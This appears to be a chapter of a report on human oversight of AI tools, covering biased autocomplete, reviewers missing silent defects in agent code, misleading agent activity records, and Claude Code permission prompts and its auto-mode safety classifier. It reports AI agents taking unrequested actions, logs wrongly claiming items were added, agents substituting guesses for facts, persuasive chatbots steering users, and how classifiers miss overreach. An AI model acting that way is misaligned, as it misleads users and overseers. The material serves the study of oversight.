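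Warnings can also fail in conversation. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but left them just as susceptible to its advice. People can miss bias in a chatbot's replies as well as in autocomplete. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when a chatbot used persuasion to steer them towards sponsored products.

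### How far the tool withdraws

An embodiment relation would explain most of these results. A writer who attends to the essay rather than the tool should notice little about the tool, especially when it agrees with them, and should regard the finished text as their own. The effect of a warning read beforehand should fade once they become absorbed in the task. A separate list should affect them less because they can look at it as an object.

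The tool still drew writers' attention, unlike the hammer that Heidegger's carpenter uses without thinking about it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one writer told Bhat and colleagues. In the 2023 sessions, suggestions were on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds that people spent writing. On average, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5% of their time, because they spent so much of it evaluating suggestions.

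The embodiment account still holds if transparency in use is limited to the selection of arguments and excludes the words. These writers read the suggestions closely, as candidates for their own next sentence. They asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, but hardly ever why the system had offered that point and not another. Being able to refuse any suggestion made them feel in control, but they could not see the arguments that the model had left out. One writer claimed not to have been influenced, citing the suggestions he or she had turned down.

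Some participants paid less attention to the tool as they got used to it. One read the first four suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing the tab key before reading to the end of the sentence. But three of the 19 participants found the assistant irritating throughout. One of these three noticed that the suggestions were skewed and argued against them. An obtrusive tool may therefore help writers notice bias while still influencing which subjects they write about.

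### Other explanations

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards the first value they saw. In a well-known experiment described in *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation*, people who saw a high number on a wheel of fortune gave higher estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations. A suggested opinion might work in the same way, which would explain how it could influence people who did not accept it. But the list should then have been a strong anchor, since people read it before they started writing, and it had the smaller effect. It is also unclear how far anchoring works on people who are unaware of it. Earlier research had found it in people who denied being influenced, but the trial in *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring* found it only in people who acknowledged an influence.

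The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments easier to recall during the survey. The list would have done the same, so the team concluded that recall is not the full explanation. Recall could still be a large part of it, because an argument that appears just as a writer is searching for one may be more memorable than the same argument in a list read earlier.

Self-persuasion fits the results better. People who have argued for a view may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, or may infer from the essay that they already held the view. This would explain why a debriefing does so little, because people still remember making the case. The results for people who accepted no suggestions are harder to explain this way, unless their own sentences also leaned towards the assistant's side. If self-persuasion is the mechanism, people who argued back should also have moved away from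 the assistant's position. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

Unlike anchoring, self-persuasion does not compete with embodiment as an explanation. It requires writers to treat the text as their own, and embodiment offers a reason why they would. However, embodiment is not necessary for a biased system to change people's judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad before seeing a biased AI's answer. They switched on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and working with it increased their own bias, even though they had not written anything with it. Embodiment therefore has to explain only the additional effect of autocomplete over the list.

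An experiment could isolate that effect by showing people the same suggestions at the same moments, either at the cursor or in a side panel, and asking them to mark any that seem slanted. If recall is responsible, suggestions in the panel should shift opinions about as much as inline ones. If embodiment is responsible, people using the panel should mark more suggestions and change their minds less.

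These results may not carry over to everyday writing. Participants in both studies were online volunteers who wrote one short piece for strangers, and nobody yet knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with daily use. People may defend their views harder in a letter that matters to them. The researchers also made their assistants far more one-sided than most products are likely to be, to see whether an effect was possible at all. A milder slant should have less effect in a single session, but it would be harder to notice, and many people would encounter it every day. The researchers could tell participants about the bias because they had chosen it, but a company may not know which opinions its model is biased toward, and then it can't give users a specific warning.

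## Agents' finished work and activity records: what reviewers catch

On March 28, 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. The light showed that the signal to close had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor core suffered severe damage.

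The plant had added this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission. Someone had recognised that operators needed to know about the valve, but the light indicated something slightly different.

An AI agent's activity record can mislead in the same way. A log entry such as "item added to cart" may reflect only the command the agent sent or the result it expected. Someone who reads the log without checking the cart is relying on the log as the operators relied on the light.

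Ihde's own example of reading instruments, which Zorn (1994) recounts from *Technics and Praxis*, is less alarming. A heating engineer sits in the basement of a university building, watching dials that show the temperature of offices and dormitories. If a reading looks odd, the engineer can walk to the dormitory and find out how warm it is. Being able to check in person makes the hermeneutic relation safe. Without that check, the engineer would be like someone stuck indoors with a faulty thermometer, unable to tell that the reading was wrong.

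The operators at Three Mile Island could not see the valve, which was inside the unoccupied containment building, but they had other readings. One emergency procedure listed a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. The shift supervisor thought the pipe was still hot from the valve's brief opening. The reading also stood out less than it should have, because a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time before the accident.

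The operators also misunderstood an accurate gauge. The water level in one tank was rising, which they took to mean that the whole system had plenty of water, so they cut the emergency pumps from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Steam was soon forming in the reactor and pushing more water into that tank. The Commission concluded that leaving the pumps on would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open. The misleading light was only part of the problem, because the operators also explained away good evidence. People who review the work of AI agents do this too, though more often they never obtain the evidence.

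### Code that passed its checks

In programming, unlike in a reactor, a reviewer can usually examine the work directly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this to test how well people catch errors in an agent's finished work. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all had at least basic Python skills, and each completed six short tasks.

For each task, participants read a description of what a piece of code had to do and asked a coding agent to write it. The agent put its code directly into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over. Participants could not see what these checks tested, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

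The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Two of each participant's six tasks began with correct code. Two began with code that failed the checks, and the checks displayed a comment explaining the problem. The other two began with code that had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants completed one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had performed, and then completed the remaining three.

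One task was to total the charges on members' accounts. The silently defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Another task was to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The faulty version also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than".

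Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results, or 39%. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed the one involving back-to-back classes. The average therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, and is not an estimate of how many errors programmers catch in general.

In Ihde's terms, a passing check result is a reading about the code, much as the light was a reading about the valve. One participant ran the test cases and the checks and, when both passed, assumed the solution was correct. The code was on the same screen throughout, so having access to it did not ensure that people used it to test the reading.

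### How the reviews failed

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one thing to evaluate the agent's code beyond running the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each task from participants' messages, test inputs and logged actions.

| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
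| The participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. When participants had such evidence, they usually recognised the defect (30 of 35 cases) and fixed it (26 of those 30). They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. Helping everyone repair the defects they had recognised would have prevented only four more failures, so most of the room for improvement is in the earlier steps of producing evidence and recognising the defect.

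Reviewers usually looked and noticed nothing wrong. In only five tasks did they see signs of a defect and misinterpret them. This is some evidence against the idea that a hermeneutic relation interferes with understanding more than with noticing, because such misinterpretations should then have been common.

The two steps are harder to separate here than with a thermometer, however, because a reviewer has to understand what the result should be before noticing that it is wrong. To notice that the code ignores refunds, a reviewer has to understand what a refund should do to the total and realise that nobody has tested it. One participant understood the task well enough to see that the supplied example did not cover a requirement to treat capital and small letters alike, so they tried it and the code failed.

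Some participants handed this part of the job to the agent as well. One mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. Another had the agent write the tests and then ran them. Dissanayake and colleagues do not object to this in principle, but they say its value depends on whether the user knows what the tests covered. An agent that has misunderstood refunds may well write a test with the same misunderstanding.

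### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated out of five how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. They gave a four or five in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed a silent defect. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not. The 12 people who worked on the back-to-back classes averaged 4.08, although 11 of them handed over faulty code. A manager who rechecked only the work that programmers felt unsure about would have missed most of the errors.

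Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 for defects that participants fixed and 3.49 for defects they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing a person's own checks with each other, because people who generally gave high ratings were not necessarily more careful than others. Participants also gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have led them to believe they had been thorough.

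The results on time have a similar weakness. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Slower reviewing probably catches more errors, but people who find a defect also have to repair it and test the repair, so some of the extra five minutes must have been spent after they found it.

Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for the others), as one would expect if they were reading and thinking. A company that judged reviewers by how busy they looked might therefore reward the wrong ones. Measures of eye movement, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

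Programming skill helped, with beginners fixing 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the direction is unsurprising. People who often delegated long tasks to an AI agent were no better at finding its errors than people who rarely did.

This result does not support the hope that people will become good overseers simply by using agents more, though it comes from self-reported experience in a small sample and so does not rule out that experience sometimes helps. Frequent use can make an agent easier to work with without teaching the user more about the work it produces. For example, an experienced user may know how to ask for billing code and still not think to test a refund.

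### After a visible failure

People notice a tool when it breaks down, as the carpenter does when the hammer head comes loose. Oversight also depends on whether the user is still paying attention when the next error comes without warning.

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled finding that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist, and said this "snapped me out of it". The experiment could test how long such an effect lasts, because some participants encountered a silent defect after a visible failure and others encountered it before.

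Overall, participants fixed silent defects at about the same rate before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The comparison is imperfect because the task order repeated in the second round, so half of the tasks counted as "before" a visible failure came after everyone had already seen one in the first round.

Timing seemed to matter more. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after the visible failure, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. (Together these make 13 of 35, or 37%, which does not quite match the 40% reported for all the tasks after a failure.) A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.046, in a test that allowed for repeated results from the same people), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

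Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly restored scrutiny and that a single success was enough to weaken it. That may be right, but the 24 tasks came from just 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. If those six people had fixed two more defects, their rate would have tripled to 27%. The researchers call the result suggestive but not conclusive.

Fading attention also doesn't fully explain the drop to 9%. If the effect of a failure wears off, people should return to their usual rate of about 39%. Perhaps a correct result after a failure reassured them that the problem was over, so they checked less well than if nothing had gone wrong. With so few people, chance is at least as likely an explanation. The rise from 39% to 50% straight after a failure is modest, and most of the contrast comes from the 9% figure.

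A larger change came between the two rounds. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds (in about 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second), but they got better at recognizing defects. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, began to suspect that the questions contained traps after learning of a failure.

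When code visibly fails its checks, the reviewer learns that the agent makes mistakes, but also that the checks catch them, which could even encourage reliance on the checks. A reviewer who is told that an approved solution was wrong learns that passing the checks is not enough, and needs to know this to find silent defects. This would explain why feedback seemed to help while visible failures made little difference overall.

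The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because every participant received the feedback and they may have improved in the second round simply through practice. Even if the feedback did make them more careful, their confidence on the tasks with silent defects hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

Two features of the experiment limit how far these results apply to ordinary work. Four of every six tasks began with faulty code, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than a generally reliable agent would, and probably made them perform better than they would at work. But they had little at stake, which probably made them perform worse. One said they would have checked more if the task had been serious.

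### What readers of the record missed

Many people who use agents get an answer and a record of the steps that led to it, and never look at code. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors with such records in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent operates a web browser. The system displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all with some familiarity with agents, took part in each of three studies.

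The first study had participants run three tasks at once, partly to see how they would cope with returning to work that had continued without them. One task was to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. This is the closest case in these studies to the light at Three Mile Island, because the participant correctly read a log that was wrong.

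Another task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price, and only two participants noticed this assumption.

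Even when participants noticed a problem, they did not always fix it or try to. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. In a third task, the agent was supposed to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. One participant noticed that it had found only five of six and thought this was probably good enough. The participant understood the omission and accepted it, so this should not count as a failure of oversight.

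Most participants complained that the records were long and repetitive, but shortening them could remove steps that reviewers need to see. In the aquarium case, a summary that left out minor steps might well leave out the one where the agent replaced a price with a guess.

The second study compared three ways of condensing the record. Participants judged whether the agent's answer to a finished task was correct. The three displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

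When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked explanation and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest how a flowchart could mislead. Several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct answer, because the agent can visit the right website and still copy the wrong number from it.

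The specification may have worked better partly because it was less comfortable to use. Participants spent the most time with it and went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the linked explanation. One participant found it so confusing that they mainly checked the agent's whole path themselves. Such difficulty would count against a product in most tests, but it may have helped here because an incomplete explanation gives readers a reason to look further.

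### A clearer display and more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features of these designs. The new display kept the full record and added a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with a list of the agent's assumptions below. Clicking on any item took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this display and some with the ordinary record, and half the answers were wrong.

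Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster with the new display, averaging 230 seconds compared with 271. Across all answers, participants were also right slightly more often with the new display, 77% of the time compared with 73%. With 48 judgements for each display, that is a difference of two answers.

The new display saved time, but the figures reported for each kind of judgement imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with it, the same number as with the ordinary record. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary record.

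The new display made people more confident, including when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 with the ordinary record and 4.82 with the new display. Each average comes from only 11 judgements, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. The results for speed are similarly uncertain. Still, a display that raises confidence without helping people find more errors is bad for oversight, because confident readers have less reason to look again.

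The green ticks may be part of the explanation, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but deliberately followed the agent's record, so a requirement that the record wrongly described as complete got a green tick. The tick had the same weakness as the light at Three Mile Island, and it made an unverified statement look like the result of an inspection.

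Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Many checked the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshots, but missed an error elsewhere. Comparing the text with a screenshot can expose a copying mistake, but it can't reveal a better source that the agent never visited. One participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search had been complete.

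Accuracy may also have been similar because participants could use the browser freely. Many did the task themselves, which would reduce any difference in accuracy between the displays. If so, the study is weaker evidence of how well people can judge from a record alone. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, particularly when little was at stake, so both the displays and the false confidence might matter more outside the laboratory.

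### Checking the product, the record and the world

A parent who receives the agent's answer about the aquarium can check it in several ways. One is to check the product, which here means reading the answer and redoing the sum. This would catch a multiplication mistake, but it would not reveal that the child's ticket price was a guess, because the arithmetic can be correct even if the price is wrong.

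Checking the record means going through the agent's steps. This could reveal the guess and the assumption about where the family lives. It could also reveal misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the answer. For example, if the agent had entered the children's names and ages on an unrelated ticket site while looking for prices, the final figure could still be correct, and only the record would show what had happened. But this check depends on the record being accurate, and it was wrong in the case of the shopper who wanted fries.

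Checking the world independently means opening the aquarium's own price list or looking in the cart, without relying on the agent's account. Like the heating engineer's walk to the dormitory, this takes time. A complete check of the aquarium answer would mean redoing most of the original task, but a parent in a hurry could still get much of the benefit by looking up the one price that affects the answer most.

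This problem affects code less because a reviewer can run it and watch what it does. For example, a reviewer can enter a charge and an equal refund in less than a minute and check that the total is zero. The test is useful because the reviewer knows the correct total from the task description, not from the agent. If the agent supplies the code, the test and the expected result, agreement between them may show only that the agent is consistent.

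Independent evidence can be indirect. The open valve heated the drain pipe regardless of the signal that controlled the light. For an agent that sends messages or buys things, a reply from the recipient or an entry on a bank statement can provide the same kind of check. The pipe was a poor warning to the operators because it had already been running hot for some time, which shows that such evidence also has to be unusual enough for people to take it seriously.

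An independent check also has to come early enough. A wrong price for an annual pass does no harm while the parent is still deciding, but if the agent has already bought the passes, a parent who finds the error has to ask for a refund. Some products therefore require the user's permission before each action. At that point the user can still stop the purchase, but has no result yet to compare with what the agent proposes.

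## Permission prompts in Claude Code: approving an agent's actions one by one

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in Manual mode pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. It shows a permission prompt, and the user allows or refuses the action.

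Reviewing the finished code can't replace approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a secret, without leaving a trace in the code.

### What a prompt shows

Suppose a developer asks for a bug fix and the agent proposes deleting a folder. The prompt shows the command, but the developer has to work out what the folder contains, whether anything else depends on it, and whether deleting it is related to the bug. If each check takes half a minute, 50 prompts take 25 minutes.

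The prompt usually gives little help with these questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, whereas file edits often come with a preview of the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) adds that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files.

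In Ihde's terms, a user deciding whether to approve a command is in a hermeneutic relation, because they read the command to learn about an event that hasn't happened yet. They must rely on the command and what they know about the project. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they make these decisions. The practitioners' answers depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. A user can learn very little about most of these from a one-line command.

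### A 97% approval rate

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 proposed actions were harmless.

The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan is written in prose and arrives once, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. The option for rejecting one is labelled "No, keep planning", so a user may choose it because they prefer another approach. The 39% is evidence that users don't approve everything they see, but it doesn't measure how much more attention they pay to plans.

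Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. As of June 2026, 62% had used a mode that turns off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A user who clicks "don't ask again" to get through an afternoon's work may not want the same rule next month.

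Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. To measure it, researchers need to know which requests should be refused, and Anthropic set up a test in which they knew this.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran.

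Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a second AI model that checks an agent's actions and blocks those it rates as too risky. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The classifier allowed six commands that the testers refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
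|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands instead of the classifier's 937, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, catching six of its 116 misses. If the two kinds of error had been unrelated, they would have caught about 16. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a few unusually difficult ones could account for most of these misses.

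The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but those who saw more than 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster.

Even so, fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, before they had much time to tire. If they had kept catching dangerous commands at their early rate, they would have caught about 179, or 36 more than they did. Even with shorter sessions or more breaks, they would therefore still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

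### What one planted command cannot show

Because each tester got only one planted command, the test can't distinguish someone who always approves from someone who had a momentary lapse. It also doesn't show which step of oversight failed. A tester who approved may not have read the command, may have read it without understanding it, or may have understood it and decided that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

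Anthropic does not report how often people or the classifier raised false alarms in this test. This matters because a tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have caught about as many dangerous commands as the average tester did. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an older version of the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

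The older version also missed nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up proposed code may or may not authorise overwriting a project's shared history. Unlike the user, the classifier has to infer from the conversation what the request meant.

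A human check should add the most here. The planted commands could not show such an advantage, because they were dangerous whatever the tester intended. Many real commands are less clear-cut. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers rated 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately on which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

### Rare threats and expected ones

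People did much better in an online game by the developer Alex Wauters, in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. In over 40,000 runs, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats (Wauters, 2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). Players missed about 12% of the plainly destructive commands, but 35% of those that would access files outside the task.

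The game also measured false alarms, which Anthropic's test left out, and players refused many harmless commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Wauters notes that threats are rare in everyday work. Rarity affects detection partly by making a reviewer's suspicions less likely to be right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of dangerous commands look odd to a reviewer, but so do 5% of safe ones. If 1,000 of a game's 3,000 commands are dangerous, 600 dangerous commands and 100 safe ones look odd, so a suspicion is right six times out of seven. If only three of the 3,000 are dangerous, about two dangerous commands and 150 safe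 ones look odd, so a suspicion is right about once in 84 times.

The second reviewer is as perceptive as the first, but nearly every suspicion they follow up wastes their time. They may reasonably start to let odd-looking commands through, and eventually stop reading closely enough to notice them. Approval fatigue, by contrast, comes from the number of prompts. A long run of harmless prompts produces both problems, so either may explain the decline in Anthropic's test.

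People's expectations separately affect what they look for. A player reads each command as a possible threat, whereas a developer in the middle of a task is more likely to ask whether the command will help finish the task. Anthropic's testers knew that someone was assessing them, but they could easily have assumed that the assessment was about their coding.

The gap between 66% and 14% can't all be attributed to rarity and expectation, because the game also used different commands, imposed a time limit and penalties, and involved people who chose to play. The players' miss rate also rose towards the end of a run, which could be because they were starting to tire or because they were running out of time.

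If a large part of the problem is that few prompts deserve attention, one remedy is to have software approve the harmless actions, so that a larger share of the remaining prompts do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a version of this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

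One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. For another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participants. The share of prompts that deserved a refusal rose from 39% to 70%, but this group blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, mostly because participants approved the actions when asked. Participants in all three groups felt in control.

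Unrequested actions were common in every group, so rarity can't explain these approvals. The participants could read what each action would do, and many probably understood it and judged it acceptable. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which some people would appreciate. An unrequested action that the user understands and welcomes isn't misbehaviour, so Yan's blocking rates partly measure how much initiative people will accept from an assistant.

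### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic concludes that auto mode is at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts. The company makes the product, paid for the study and benefits if people let the agent run for longer. In the same article, it reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

The more serious objection is that the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably read more carefully, though how much more is unclear. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents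 involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who had not. These are self-reports, but they suggest that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review prompts carefully.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own modes, and Anthropic had advised them to review actions themselves on high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed this advice, the manual sessions would have included more work where serious harm was possible. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't overall rates of harm for either mode.

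There are still few outside tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. According to Yan's summary, some actions that exceeded the user's authority got through.

Despite these objections, the classifier probably does catch more clearly dangerous commands than developers would. Even if developers working on their own projects caught them at five times the testers' rate, they would catch only 68%, compared with the classifier's 89%. The comparison is less reliable for actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. In its earlier article, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its tests support replacing habitual approval with a classifier, but they don't show that a classifier is better than a careful person who knows the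 project.

### From approving to interrupting

People can also oversee an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users shifted toward this approach with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

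Experienced users therefore approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to intervening when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

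Some of the increase in interruptions may come from users who have turned off the prompts and so have to interrupt to stop a bad action, instead of refusing it at the prompt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The two trends are also averages across many users, so they don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt.

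People interrupt mostly to get the work they wanted. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People may therefore be good at keeping the work on track and still miss a dangerous command that doesn't hold up the task.

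### Checking moves into the background

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in the early summer of 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control. Anthropic has since made automatic review the default for most of its users. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, and later for terminal sessions on every plan. Users can still switch back to Manual mode.

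In auto mode, most file reads and edits inside the project proceed unchecked, and the classifier reviews most other actions. If it blocks one, the agent usually tries another approach. The user sees a notification and can find the action in a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval.

Auto mode moves routine checking from a hermeneutic relation to a background relation. In Manual mode, the user at least has a command to read, even if they approve it by habit. In auto mode, the classifier runs without the user's attention, like heating, and the user usually notices it only when it blocks something. If it allows a dangerous action, the user gets no notification and the action does not appear in the list of blocks, so a session in which the classifier missed something looks the same to the user as one in which there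 was nothing to catch.

Skitka's students were in a similar position when their computer aid failed to announce an event. They could have checked the gauges, but they often missed the event. A developer can also watch the agent's activity for problems, but the classifier blocks so many dangerous actions that the developer has very little reason to stay alert. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 89% of those, the developer would see about one dangerous action go ahead in every 9,000.

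Auto mode may also remove other occasions for the user to pay attention. In February, Anthropic described an agent's pauses to ask questions as an important kind of oversight, and reported that Claude Code paused to ask them more often than people interrupted it. According to its current documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This makes it easier to leave the agent alone, but users may lose chances to discover that it has misunderstood an ambiguous request.

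Users can still review a plan before the agent starts, and they appear to take plans more seriously than permission prompts. The first option for approving a plan is usually to accept it and continue in auto mode. A user who chooses this may not check anything else until the work is finished, and the plan can't show whether the agent later departs from it.

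## AI listed as an employee: how managers review its drafts

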